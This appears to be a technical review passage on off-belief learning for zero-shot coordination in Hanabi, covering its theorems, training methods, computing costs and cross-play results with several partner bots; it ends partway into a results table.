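At level k of off-belief learning, players interpret past moves as if level k−1 players had chosen them, and expect everyone to follow level k from now on. Hu and colleagues present this as a way to control how many steps of reasoning a team uses without making it plan badly. Even at level 1, players plan their future moves as a coordinated team, whereas in a best-response hierarchy, a team that uses few steps of reasoning also plans badly.

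A level-2 player can draw conclusions from its partner's actions because a level-1 player, unlike a random one, chooses its actions for a reason. If a level-1 player passes up a move that looks good, it has probably seen something that makes the move worse than it looks. If it gives a hint about a card, the card is probably useful.

In the earlier example, the level-1 sender's hint makes a lone green card 77% likely to be playable, but a level-1 receiver keeps its estimate at 30%. A level-2 receiver raises its estimate to 77% and may play the card. The level-2 sender expects this, so it can save the second hint that a level-1 receiver would have needed. It also has a reason to avoid pointing at unplayable cards. If it points out a lone green card 60% of the time when the card is playable and 1% of the time when it is not, a level-3 receiver would estimate a 96% chance that the card is playable.

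Like self-play, higher levels of off-belief learning turn a small habit into an instruction, but here the habit starts for a reason rather than by accident. Hu and colleagues trace the conventions of their higher-level Hanabi agents to the order in which level 1 gives hints. To get its partner to play a card, level 1 sometimes names the colour first and sometimes the rank, choosing whichever is more likely, given what both players know, to leave the partner with a card it can play. Level 2 learns that pattern and infers more from the first hint, and later levels reinforce it. Since level 1 chooses its hints for the same reasons in every training run, separate runs should develop the same conventions.

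### Signals that the level below never sends

In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels, although an exact calculation gives the same policy at every level from 1 up. A level-1 Alice has no reason to treat cats and dogs differently when she uses the light, so a level-2 Bob who sees the light on should still consider both pets equally likely.

A level-1 Alice almost never uses the light. At T = 1, she turns it on in about 0.8% of games. At T = 0.1, she does so in fewer than one in ten billion billion games, so a program that learns from examples will never encounter it. At T = 0, the probability is exactly zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer. Camerer and colleagues mention that a random level 0 avoids this problem because it takes every action with some probability. Later levels are not guaranteed to do so unless the designer makes them.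 For example, *CHBench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, gives each level above zero a fixed chance of choosing an action that is not the best.

Even rare examples can mislead a learner. Suppose a level-2 Bob learns from 10,000 games at T = 1. The light is on in about 82 of them, and he will prefer guessing to bailing out if more than 52.5% of those games involve the same pet. With so few examples, chance alone produces that imbalance more than half the time. A code can then start to form, as it does in self-play, and the next level will learn from a signal that now has a meaning. Another run may settle on the opposite code.

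Hu and colleagues give this explanation in general terms, saying that some situations occur too rarely to learn from and that each level amplifies the noise from the one below. They suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages a learner from fitting noise). A higher temperature makes rare signals more common, but it also makes players choose worse actions more often. The divergence was much smaller in Hanabi, where level-4 agents scored about a third of a point less in cross-play than in self-play.

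## What do the theorems guarantee, and what do they leave out?

Hu and colleagues prove four theorems about off-belief learning. They apply to an ideal program that lists every action-observation history in a game and calculates every belief and value exactly. The theorems assume that players take turns, that the game ends within a fixed number of moves, t_max, and that everyone knows the reference policy π₀. Agents that learn from samples can fall short of these results, as the higher-level agents in the cat-and-dog game did.

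### One reference policy gives one result

By Theorem 1, any π₀ and any temperature T above zero together determine exactly one π₁. The proof calculates π₁ backward from the end of the game and shows that each step has only one possible result. A player's history gets longer with every move, so no history can occur twice in the same game, and the calculation can start with the longest histories. The value is zero once the game is over. At each earlier turn, π₀ fixes the player's belief, and the calculation has already determined how everyone will play from the next turn on. Each action therefore has only one possible value, and the softmax turns these values into one set of probabilities.

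Designers who do this calculation separately get identical policies, so their agents score as much in cross-play as in self-play. The theorems guarantee this only for partners who have computed the same policy, not for people or agents trained by another method.

Uniqueness also keeps agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Renaming Hanabi's colours changes neither the rules nor a random π₀, so the calculation must produce the same policy under the new names. Level 1 therefore treats all colours alike. Other-Play achieves this too, but its designer has to list the game's symmetries in advance.

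Theorem 1 is stated for any π₀, but a belief is defined only for histories that π₀ can produce. For their algorithms, Hu and colleagues also require π₀ to give every action nonzero probability. A policy computed at a temperature above zero meets this requirement, so it can serve as the next reference policy.

The temperature has to be above zero because of ties. Suppose Bob could not bail out in the cat-and-dog game. When he sees only the light, "cat" and "dog" are both worth zero on average, so at T = 0 he may choose either. He could say "cat" when the light is on and "dog" when it is off. Alice would then use the light as a code, and they would earn 10 points every time. This pair would meet the definition of an optimal grounded policy, because Bob never picks an action that looks worse than another under his grounded belief. But a different run could settle on the opposite code, and a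 player from one run paired with a player from the other would score −10. At any temperature above zero, the softmax makes Bob guess each pet half the time, so no code can form. At a low temperature, Alice then spends points to show him the pet.

Learned values rarely tie exactly, and small errors in them can have the same effect as breaking a tie arbitrarily. Suppose two actions are equally good, but a program overestimates one of them by 0.05 points. It takes that action 1.65 times as often as the other at T = 0.1, and 148 times as often at T = 0.01. A very low temperature can therefore bring back the arbitrary choices that Theorem 1 rules out. The Hanabi agents of Hu and colleagues learn from the value of the best next action, as if T were zero, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

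Agents from separate training runs can still play almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of off-belief learning four times, up to level 6 in two-player Hanabi. The agents averaged 24.35 points in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play.

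### Each round preserves the score, apart from a small loss

Theorem 2 compares the average score of the new policy with that of the old one:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max T / e,

where e is about 2.718. As T approaches zero, a round of off-belief learning cannot make the team worse. This is not obvious, since players who follow π₁ misjudge why their partners acted as they did.

The proof starts with a team that follows π₀ for the whole game, then switches it to π₁ one turn at a time, working back from the last turn to the first. Each step changes how one player acts on one turn. Everyone really has followed π₀ before that turn, so the player's belief is correct. Everyone will follow π₁ after it, so the player also predicts the rest of the game correctly, including how later players will misread its move. The values the player assigns to its actions are therefore true averages, and the action with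 the highest value does at least as well on average as π₀'s choice.

The cat-and-dog game needs only two steps. If Alice and Bob both act at random, they average −0.875 points. If Bob switches to level 1 while Alice stays random, he bails out when he sees only the light and names the pet when she shows it to him, which raises the average to 1.75. If Alice then switches too, she always shows him the pet, and they earn 5.

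In this example, Theorem 2 guarantees only that level 1 will score at least −0.875. When the reference policy plays very badly, the guarantee is easy to meet and gives little indication of how well level 1 will play. Hu and colleagues write that the theorem implies gradually increasing scores over repeated rounds, but it only limits how far scores can fall. In the cat-and-dog game, for example, the exact score stays at 5 points from level 1 on.

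The loss term comes from the softmax, which sometimes picks an action other than the best one. The researchers' Hanabi program allows 80 moves per game, so with T = 0.01 the formula gives a maximum loss of 80 × 0.01 / e, or about 0.29 points.

That figure is too low because the supporting lemma contains an error. According to the lemma, a softmax choice is worth on average at most T/e, or about 0.37T, less than the best action. This is true for two actions, but with three actions worth 0, −1.5T and −1.5T, the average loss is 0.46T. The proof replaces the softmax's denominator with the number of actions, N. The true denominator is never larger than N, so this step understates the loss. Theorem 2 as written therefore fails for a one-move game with these three rewards and a π₀ that always takes the best action.

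The theorem holds again with a larger constant. *Finite-Time Error Analysis of Soft Q-Learning* (2024) proves that a softmax choice among N actions loses at most T ln N. A player in two-player Hanabi has at most 20 possible moves, so the loss over 80 moves at T = 0.01 is at most 2.4 points. The exact worst case for one choice is wT, where w solves

w eʷ = (N − 1) / e.

For 20 actions, w is about 1.52, which lowers the limit to 1.2 points per game. The team would lose that much only if it faced 19 alternatives on every turn, each about 0.025 points worse than the best move, so the usual loss is probably much smaller. The limit applies to each round separately, so the losses over four rounds could in principle total nearly 5 points. With either constant, the loss disappears as T approaches zero.

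### Where repeated rounds can settle

If another round of off-belief learning leaves the policy unchanged, level k is the same as level k−1, and the players correctly assume that the current policy chose the past moves. By Theorem 3, such a policy is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

The proof at temperature zero starts from the fact that each player takes the best action at every history, given correct beliefs about the past and correct predictions about the future. It then uses the one-shot deviation principle, by which a player who can't gain by changing a single action can't gain by changing several. In any plan with several changes, everyone returns to the original policy after the last one, so that last change is a single change and can't help. Dropping it leaves a plan that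 is at least as good, and the same argument removes the other changes one by one.

At higher temperatures, each choice falls slightly short of the best, and these shortfalls add up to ε. Hu and colleagues give ε = t_max T / e, but the error in the lemma affects this value too. A safe replacement is t_max T ln N. The result holds at every point in the game, including situations the team would normally avoid. Game theorists call this an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium.

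Level 1 need not be an equilibrium. In the green-card example, a level-1 receiver may do better by taking the hint as evidence that the card is playable, even if its partner plays exactly as before.

Nobody has proved that repeated rounds always settle on one policy. Theorem 2 shows that, in the limit as T approaches zero, scores never fall from one round to the next. They also can't rise above the best possible score, so they must level off, but the policies could in principle still alternate between equally good ones.

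A team can also settle on an equilibrium that is far from the best. In the original cat-and-dog game, Alice pays to show Bob the pet and they earn 5. If only Alice starts using the light as a code, Bob bails out and they earn 0.5. If only Bob starts reading the light as a code, they still earn 5, because Alice never uses it. They can reach 10 only if both change together, and Theorem 3 does not cover joint deviations.

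### When level 1 is grounded

Under Theorem 4, a reference policy π₀ produces an optimal grounded policy as T approaches zero if it either chooses each action with fixed probabilities or uses only information that everyone can see, such as the number of hint tokens left. For fixed probabilities, the proof uses the cancellation in Bayes' rule that makes a random player's moves uninformative. The same cancellation works for public information because a player's own history includes everything public. Every trajectory the player still considers possible therefore has the same public record, and π₀ gives the past moves the same probability in each. The belief under π₀ is then the grounded belief, and the rest follows from the definition of an optimal grounded policy.

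Designers therefore do not have to agree on which uninformative policy to use as π₀. One designer could use a π₀ that usually hints and another a π₀ that usually discards, and their level-1 agents would still be the same. In ordinary best response, the choice of π₀ can change the result.

Hanabi does not quite meet the theorem's conditions when π₀ chooses uniformly among the legal moves, because the number of legal hints depends on the receiver's hidden hand. For example, suppose a player hints "green" and points at one card. The partner's hand might be a green 1, red 2, blue 3, white 4 and yellow 5, which allows ten hints. With five possible plays and five possible discards, the random player has 20 legal moves and gives this hint with probability 1/20. If the hand is instead a green 1, three red 1s and a red 2, only four hints are legal, so the probability is 1/14. By Bayes' rule, the hint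 therefore multiplies the odds of the second hand relative to the first by 1.43. A discard by the random player would also be slightly informative, for the same reason.

Fukushima and colleagues measured how much this matters. They simulated a partner that chose uniformly among legal hints and compared how often the receiver's plays failed with the failure rate predicted from the hints' literal content alone. For a receiver that played the card it had just received a hint about, the predicted rate was 72.20% and the actual rate was 71.76%, a difference of 0.44 percentage points. The difference was 0.53 points for a receiver that played random cards and 0.10 points for one that played only its safest card, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The games were short, with only four to six plays by the receiver, so the effect could differ in full-length games.

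A small change to the reference policy removes the effect. The player can pick one of its partner's cards at random and then name either its colour or its rank with equal probability. If the partner holds five cards, the probability of hinting "green" is then the number of green cards divided by ten. The receiver sees which cards the hint points at, so it learns nothing more from that probability. In about 2.06 million plays with partners that hinted this way, Fukushima and colleagues found an average difference of −0.01 percentage points, consistent with zero.

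The exception weakens only Theorem 4. Designers who all use the same random legal player still compute identical level-1 policies, but these policies are not perfectly grounded.

### When players move at the same time

Theorem 1 can fail when players move simultaneously. Hu and colleagues give the example of two players who each choose one of two options at the same moment, scoring 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. There are no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. The backward calculation also fails, because the value of each player's choice depends on what the other chooses at that moment.

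If both players choose the first option with probability p, the softmax requires

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1) / T)).

When T is ½ or more, the only solution is p = ½, but for smaller T there are three. At T = 0.1, both players may choose the first option almost every time, choose the second almost every time, or choose evenly between them. Players from separate runs can settle on different options and fail to match when paired.

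Forkel and colleagues prove a more general version of the high-temperature result for self-play with a reward for varied behaviour. The weight on that reward acts like a temperature. When it is high enough, idealised training in any Dec-POMDP leads to the same policy wherever it starts, but that policy may be too random to coordinate well. The researchers tested a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the pet loses 8 points and Bob can bail out for 1. When the weight was high enough to prevent arbitrary codes, Alice bailed out for 1 point. Showing Bob the pet could have earned 2, but his choices were too unreliable.

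Off-belief learning at a low temperature would earn the 2 points, because Bob would ignore the light but reliably name a pet he could see. In turn-based games, fixing the beliefs makes the result unique without making the players act erratically.

Hu and colleagues extend the method to simultaneous moves by putting the moves in order and hiding each one until all the players have chosen. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) proves that a simultaneous game always has a sequential version whose best solution is also best for the original. Ordering the moves therefore does not rule out the best result, although off-belief learning may not find it.

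In the matching game, the second player now assumes that π₀ made the first player's choice. If π₀ is random, both options look equally good to the second player, who picks each half the time. The first player expects this and does the same. The result is unique, but the players match only half the time. Strangers can do no better when nothing distinguishes the two options. If π₀ instead chose the first option 60% of the time, then at a temperature near zero both players would choose that option and always match.

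The order itself can change the result. Consider a game with these shared scores:

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes up | 4 | 0 |
| Alice goes down | 2 | 3 |

Suppose Alice moves second, π₀ is random and T is close to zero. She assumes Bob is equally likely to have gone left or right, so she expects an average of 2 from going up and 2.5 from going down, and she goes down. Bob anticipates this and goes right, and they score 3. If Bob moves second instead, he expects an average of 3 from going left and 1.5 from going right, so he goes left. Alice anticipates this and goes up, and they score 4.

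Further levels do not raise the lower score. When Alice moves second at level 2, she assumes that Bob went right, as he does at level 1, so she still goes down. Both results are equilibria, and the team can raise its score from 3 to 4 only if both players change their strategies.

Designers therefore have to agree in advance on the order of moves as well as the learning rule. If one designer has Alice move second and the other has Bob move second, their mixed pairs will score 2 or 0.

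## How is it trained when the game is too large to enumerate?

The theorems describe a program that works through every action-observation history in a game. This is practical for the cat-and-dog game but not for Hanabi, where a player can have up to 20 possible moves. Ten turns with 20 options each allow about ten trillion sequences of moves for a single deal. Hu and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the Q-values from simulated games.

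In games too large to enumerate, off-belief learning builds on Q-learning. After each move, a Q-learning program calculates a target, which is an improved estimate of what the move was worth, and adjusts its neural network to bring the network's estimate closer to the target. With two players, the target for Alice's move can be the sum of the reward for that move, the reward for Bob's reply, and the network's estimate of Alice's best option on her next turn. Using the network's estimate instead of playing the game to the end is called bootstrapping.

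Ordinary Q-learning takes these rewards from the real game, but off-belief learning needs the hidden cards to be distributed as if π₀ had chosen every earlier move. Hu and colleagues describe two ways to produce this distribution.

### Playing the reference policy first

The simpler method, Q-OBL, gets the right distribution by playing π₀. All players follow π₀ up to a chosen turn and π₁ from then on, and the program updates the network only for the decision on that turn. Hu and colleagues state that this converges to the off-belief learning policy if the program keeps a separate value for every history and π₀ gives every action a nonzero probability.

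The method wastes most of its games because π₀ rarely reaches the situations that matter for training π₁. For a given deal, a random team with 20 options per turn reproduces a particular ten-move opening about once in ten trillion games. Random teams also score close to zero in Hanabi, so they almost never reach positions with several half-built stacks, where a good team makes many of its decisions.

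### Sampling an imagined hand

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use learned-belief OBL. The players follow π₁ from the first move, apart from occasional random moves for exploration, and the program replaces the hidden cards whenever it calculates a target. Alice would need only her own hand to reconstruct the position, so the program draws a hand she might hold if π₀ had chosen all the past moves.

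A second neural network, the belief model, supplies these hands. Before training π₁, the researchers run many games between π₀ players and train the belief model to predict a player's hand from that player's history. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to help Hanabi agents look for better moves during a game.

Hanabi has 25 kinds of card, so there are nearly ten million ways to fill five places in a hand. Instead of giving each hand its own probability, the model predicts one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

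P(h | τⁱ) = Π_k P(h_k | τⁱ, h₁, …, h_{k−1}).

Here h is the whole hand and h_k is its kth card. Each step needs only 25 probabilities, which depend on the earlier cards in the hand. For example, the deck has only one green 5, so if the oldest card is the green 5, none of the others can be. Training minimises −Σ_k log P(h_k | τⁱ, h₁, …, h_{k−1}), which is large when the model gives the true cards a low probability. The simulators keep producing new games during training, so the model can't memorise a fixed set.

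For level 1, the model only has to learn something very close to the grounded belief, which a program could calculate by counting cards. A learned model becomes much more useful at level 2, when past moves carry information. *Learned Belief Search* tested a learned model on 1,000 games played by a self-play agent. The model predicted the hidden cards considerably better than card counting did, but not as well as an exact calculation, especially late in the game.

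### One turn in Hanabi

Suppose Alice knows that one of her cards is green. The green stack is empty and no other green card is in view. In the real game, the card is a green 3. The program handles her turn as follows:

1. Alice's network estimates the value of each action from her history. She decides to play the green card.
2. The belief model draws a hand for her. In this hand, the green card is a 1 and another card is a red 1.
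3. The program plays the green card in an imagined game where Alice holds this hand. The play succeeds and earns 1 point.
4. Bob replies in the imagined game, using π₁. He sees the red 1 and hints that it is red, which earns nothing.
5. The network estimates that Alice's best option on her next imagined turn is worth 14 more points. The target is 1 + 0 + 14 = 15, ignoring a very slight discount on later rewards.
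6. The real game continues from the real cards. Alice's green 3 fails, the team loses a life and Bob takes his turn.

Steps 3 and 4 together make up a fictitious transition. Alice's history before her move is the same in both games because she can't see the cards that differ, so the program can use the imagined result to update the value of playing the green card in her real history.

The target does not depend on whether the real play fails or succeeds. Over many visits to the same history, an accurate belief model samples a playable card 30% of the time, so the network learns the value of a play with a 30% chance of success, even if Bob's actual habits make such plays succeed 77% of the time.

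### Keeping the imagined games cheap

The program starts a new imagined game on every turn of every real game, so the imagined games have to be quick. The main obstacle is the network's memory. Hanabi agents often use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a running summary of the game from turn to turn. Bob can see Alice's cards, so an ordinary LSTM would include them in his summary. After giving Alice a different hand for an imagined game, the program would have to replay the game from the beginning to correct Bob's summary.

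*Learned Belief Search* avoids this by giving the LSTM only public information, such as past hints, plays and discards. A separate network without memory takes the public information and the hand Bob currently sees. The program multiplies the two networks' outputs element by element. When it changes Alice's hand, it reruns only the network without memory.

The split works in Hanabi because Bob's current view and the public record together contain everything he has seen. Any card that has left Alice's hand is on the table, where everyone can see it. In a game without this property, the program would have to reconstruct the whole game for each sampled hand. The networks are fairly small. A Hanabi agent in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) has a public-LSTM policy network with 5.9 million parameters and a belief network with about 7 million.

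The imagined games also change what the program stores. A Q-learning program keeps past games and trains on each one several times. It can normally update all the targets in a game by running that game through its latest network once. Off-belief learning can't do this, because each target comes from its own imagined game. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate each target once, during play, and store it with the real game.

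A stored target can become outdated as the network improves. The researchers found training fairly stable, because new games arrive so quickly that the program uses each one only four or five times before replacing it. They run 6,400 games at once on 40 processor cores. Two graphics processors (GPUs) choose moves, one trains the network, and one or two run the belief model. With the same infrastructure, a standard self-play method trained on more games and scored 24.27 in two-player Hanabi, compared with 23.83 in earlier work.

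### The training target does not match the definition

In the definition of off-belief learning, the value of an action includes V^π₁, the reward the team would earn if everyone followed π₁ from then on. The training target replaces most of this with the network's estimate at Alice's next turn. That estimate uses the belief B_π₀, so it is computed as if π₀ had chosen every earlier move, including the reply that Bob has just chosen with π₁. If Bob based his reply on something Alice can't see, the target doesn't account for the connection between that information and his reply.

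A small game, constructed here for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows that this can change the policy. Alice can take 7 points and end the game, or continue. If she continues, Bob sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly moves left or right. Alice, who can't see the coin, then guesses how it landed. A wrong guess earns nothing, and a correct guess earns these amounts:

| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
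|---|---|---|
| Bob moved left | 10 | 8 |
| Bob moved right | 8 | 10 |

Suppose π₀ is random and the temperature is close to zero. Alice considers heads and tails equally likely whichever way Bob moves. After a left move, guessing heads is worth ½ × 10 = 5 and guessing tails is worth ½ × 8 = 4, so she guesses heads. After a right move, she guesses tails for the same reason. Bob predicts this, so he moves left on heads and right on tails. Alice always guesses correctly and they earn 10.

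By the definition, continuing is worth 10, so Alice should continue. To calculate the target, the program samples a coin toss and lets Bob make the correct move, but then uses Alice's own estimate of what her guess is worth, which is 5 however the coin lands. A program trained on this target takes the 7 points, which is 3 less than continuing is worth.

The difference affects only rewards from Alice's next turn onward. The program calculates earlier rewards directly in the imagined game, using Bob's actual π₁ reply. In Hanabi, the target could value a later play by Alice as if it had only a 30% chance of success, when π₁'s hinting conventions would make it 77% likely to succeed.

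With a different reference policy, the target can also be too high. Suppose Alice can again take 7 or continue, but after Bob's move she just collects a payoff. Moving left pays 10 on heads and 2 on tails, while moving right pays 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Under π₀, Alice almost always takes the 7, and Bob almost always moves left on heads and right on tails. Under π₁, Bob always moves left because it pays more on both heads and tails, so continuing is worth (10 + 2) / 2 = 6.

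By the definition, Alice should take the 7. But the target is computed as if a left move were a sign of heads, which puts the value of continuing at almost 10. So Alice continues, and the team's average score falls from about 7 to 6. Theorem 2 rules out such a drop at low temperatures for policies that follow the definition, but its guarantee does not extend to policies trained on the target.

Uniqueness also holds for the target version, because a program can calculate it backward from the end of the game too. The difference disappears if repeated rounds settle on one policy, because π₀ and π₁ are then the same.

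Hu and colleagues present the formula behind the target as an equation for the Q-values they defined, and their proof of Theorem 1 makes a similar substitution. Cui and colleagues' *Off-Team Learning* also includes a bootstrapped value in its problem statement. Neither paper mentions the difference, and there seems to be no published discussion of it, though one would be easy to miss. Its effect on Hanabi agents is unknown.

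The program could reduce the difference by playing each imagined game for more turns before using the network's estimate. With an accurate belief model, playing to the end would remove the difference. That would probably be slow, judging by the timings in *Learned Belief Search*, which describes a method that plays out imagined games to choose moves. A full game of Hanabi took 6 seconds when the program looked one step ahead, 47 seconds at 16 steps and 121 seconds when it played every imagined game to the end.

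### When the belief model meets unfamiliar games

Learned-belief OBL also suffers from covariate shift, because the belief model learns from games between π₀ players but predicts hands in games between π₁ players. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, where the model learns from random teams that score almost nothing and then predicts hands in games where the team scores about 20 points.

In unfamiliar positions, the model may draw hands that contradict what the players already know, such as a hand with a red card where a hint has shown the card to be green. Hanabi programs normally use a checker to reject such hands. Cui and colleagues measured the problem in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three, which increases the difference between levels. They also removed the checker, so that an impossible hand would corrupt the imagined game. The ordinary belief model then produced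 a valid hand on only about 83% of turns while level 1 was training.

Off-belief learning requires a belief model that estimates what π₁'s moves would reveal about the hidden cards if π₀ had made them. Training the model on π₁'s games in the usual way would instead teach it what those moves reveal when π₁ makes them.

Cui and colleagues address this with off-team belief learning. Players in the real game follow π₁, so the belief model is trained on positions that π₁ reaches. On each turn, the program samples a hidden hand from the current belief model, and π₀ chooses the next action as if that hand were the real one. The program records the resulting history and hand as a training example, then returns to the real game. If the model's beliefs are accurate on one turn, these examples train it to have accurate beliefs on the next, assuming π₀ made the moves. In the experiments, half the games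 used this procedure and half used ordinary belief training.

The table shows average cross-play scores in the two-life game. The percentages in brackets show how far cross-play fell below self-play.

| Level | Ordinary, with checker | Off-team, with checker | Ordinary, no checker | Off-team, no checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 (0.84%) | 21.05 (0.05%) | 16.71 (1.56%) | 21.15 (0.09%) |
| 2 | 22.92 (2.18%) | 23.41 (0.56%) | 21.24 (4.28%) | 23.48 (0.38%) |
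| 3 | 23.05 (3.27%) | 23.76 (0.46%) | 22.53 (4.43%) | 23.83 (0.33%) |

Off-team belief learning produced valid hands more than 99.5% of the time, so removing the checker had little effect on it. Its largest gain, 4.4 points, came in a setting the researchers designed to make bad samples harmful. With the checker in place, it gained 0.9 points at level 1 and 0.7 at level 3. The smaller gap between self-play and cross-play also suggests that errors in the belief models were one reason separate runs diverged.

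### Training with other partners

The same kind of mismatch can arise in an agent's policy when the agent plays with unfamiliar partners, as it did for the level-k agents trained in sequence. Cui and colleagues address this with off-team off-belief learning, which trains the agent in games with other partners.

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent would adapt to those partners' habits. Off-belief learning avoids this because its target depends on the agent's history and the belief model, regardless of who made the moves. The partners affect only which histories come up. In the imagined games, the reply still comes from π₁.

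The researchers tested this in standard three-life Hanabi. Each level trained in games with itself, the level below and the level above. In another version, they trained the belief models on the same wider range of games. The cross-play scores were:

| Level | Ordinary off-belief learning | Other partners | Other partners and broader belief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 21.31 | 21.61 |
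| 2 | 23.75 | 23.72 | 23.78 |
| 3 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.22 |
| 4 | 24.03 | 24.22 | 24.29 |
| 5 | 23.99 | 24.24 | 24.30 |

Training with extra partners made little difference up to level 3. After that, ordinary agents' scores fell slightly, while agents trained with extra partners continued to improve. At level 5, ordinary agents scored 1.28% lower in cross-play than in self-play, compared with 0.12% lower for agents trained with extra partners.

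Cui and colleagues also trained an agent to play with a specific partner, using 3,200 of that partner's recorded games. This is no longer zero-shot coordination, since the agent trains on data from its future partner. With an Other-Play partner that mostly communicates through rank hints, the agent's average score rose from 14.47 to 15.66. With a human proxy, it rose from 16.19 to 16.64. Both gains are less than twice their standard error, so they could be due to chance. The number of games in which the agent caused the team to lose all its lives also fell, by about 25% with the rank-hinting partner and 29% with the human proxy. Cross-play scores fell by about 0.1 points.

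Cui and colleagues describe both off-team methods as heuristics that do not converge to exact solutions. Off-team belief learning also needs π₀ to choose sensible actions in positions it may never have reached in its own games. A random π₀ meets this requirement automatically, but a trained reference policy at a higher level may not.

### The cost of training

Training with off-belief learning requires a simulator, because records of real games contain only what happened with the real cards. Chirra and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation, along with the extra computing needed to train several levels.

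Each level needs its own policy and, unless it is the last, a belief model of that policy's play. Researchers can save time by starting each new policy from the previous level's network. Forkel and colleagues did this in their version, which replaces Q-learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a method that adjusts the policy directly. They used 10 billion game steps for level 1 and 5 billion for each later level, or 35 billion in total through level 6.

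On a single GPU, one off-belief learning run to level 6 in two-player Hanabi took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 for ordinary self-play with PPO. With three players, a run to level 4 also took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 60 for self-play. By these figures, off-belief learning took roughly six times as long with two players and four times as long with three. It used only 3.5 and 2.5 times as many steps, so each step must also have taken longer, probably because of the belief models and imagined games.

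Cui and colleagues instead used synchronous training, as in their level-k experiments. This takes less time but requires enough computing power to train all the levels at once.

The amount of computation required also makes it hard to find out how much implementation details matter. Theorem 1 makes the exact result unique, but a designer still has to choose a learning algorithm, a network, a way to train the belief model and a rule for rejecting bad samples. Chirra and colleagues took agents from two existing implementations and paired them with the same bots, which had been trained on human games. Level-4 agents trained with Q-learning scored 19.70, while level-6 agents trained with PPO scored 14.92. Because the agents differed in both level and training method, we can't tell from this comparison which was responsible for the gap.

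Wolski and colleagues compared eleven variants of Other-Play. They first trained 176 agents with 22 variants, which took up to nine hours per agent, and discarded those with low self-play scores. Off-belief learning takes 240 hours per agent in Hanabi, so training 176 agents on a single GPU would take nearly five years.

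## How do the agents play in two-player Hanabi, and what conventions do they form?

Hu and colleagues trained off-belief learning up to level 4 in two-player Hanabi, running the whole process five times with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained five agents with level-k reasoning and five with Other-Play, which stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. For ordinary self-play, they reused the twelve SAD agents from the earlier Other-Play experiments. The SAD agents' network designs vary, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the rest. Each model played 5,000 games per test.

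The last three columns of the table show average scores with partners that none of the off-belief learning agents had met in training.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
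| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score almost 21 out of 25 points, so players can earn most of the points while taking every hint literally. Level 2 adds 2.4 points in cross-play, level 3 adds 0.4 and level 4 adds less than 0.1. By level 4, agents from separate runs score two points more together than Other-Play agents do.

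### Three unfamiliar partners

Rank Bot, one of the five Other-Play agents, usually tells its partner to play a card by naming the card's rank. For example, if the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and its partner draws the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3" and relies on the partner to assume the card is red.

Color Bot would hint "red" for the same card. Only one of the twelve runs in the original Other-Play experiments had produced an agent like this, so Hu and colleagues made one by giving extra reward for colour hints during the first half of training. This extra reward also encouraged some arbitrary conventions. The results became more consistent when they hid the record of the last action from the agent.

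Clone Bot stands in for a human player. Hu and colleagues trained a network on 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena to predict each player's next move, and the bot makes the move to which the network assigns the highest probability. They shuffled the colours at random during training, because a good move is still good when the colours are swapped. This raised the bot's score when playing with a copy of itself from 19.93 to 21.01.

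Other-Play's score of 22.81 with Rank Bot overstates how well it plays with unfamiliar partners, since Rank Bot came from the same five runs. Other-Play scores only 4.05 with Color Bot. Off-belief learning at level 4 scores at least 14 with all three partners.

Higher-level agents do not score better with every partner, however. The score with Rank Bot peaks at 15.99 at level 2 and falls to 14.46 at level 4, a drop of a little over twice its standard error. Over the same levels, the score with Color Bot rises from 18.74 to 21.78. This is probably because higher-level agents increasingly use colour hints to mean "play this card", which suits Color Bot but not Rank Bot. Cross-play does not reveal this weakness, because agents from every run share the preference for colour hints.

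With Clone Bot as partner, the average score rises at every level, but most of the gain comes at level 2, and the last increase, from 16.54 to 16.76, could be due to chance. Level 4 scores about twice as much with Clone Bot as Other-Play does, but about four points less than Clone Bot scores with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues thought that off-belief learning would probably also do much better than Other-Play with people, but they did not test this.

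### Stronger models of human players

A program that only imitates people can play badly in positions that are rare in its training games. So Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger human proxies for the AH2AC2 benchmark. They used 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, a site where players follow the published H-Group conventions.

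The proxies began as two clones trained on these games, and were then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from the clones' original choices. In self-play, the clones had scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1% and averaged 22.76 points. In games they had not seen, the proxies matched the human player's move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones.

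The proxies run on a private server, and each entrant plays 1,000 games with them. Entrants can train on a public set of 1,858 two-player human games. The first results were:

| Method | Mean score with proxies | Median score |
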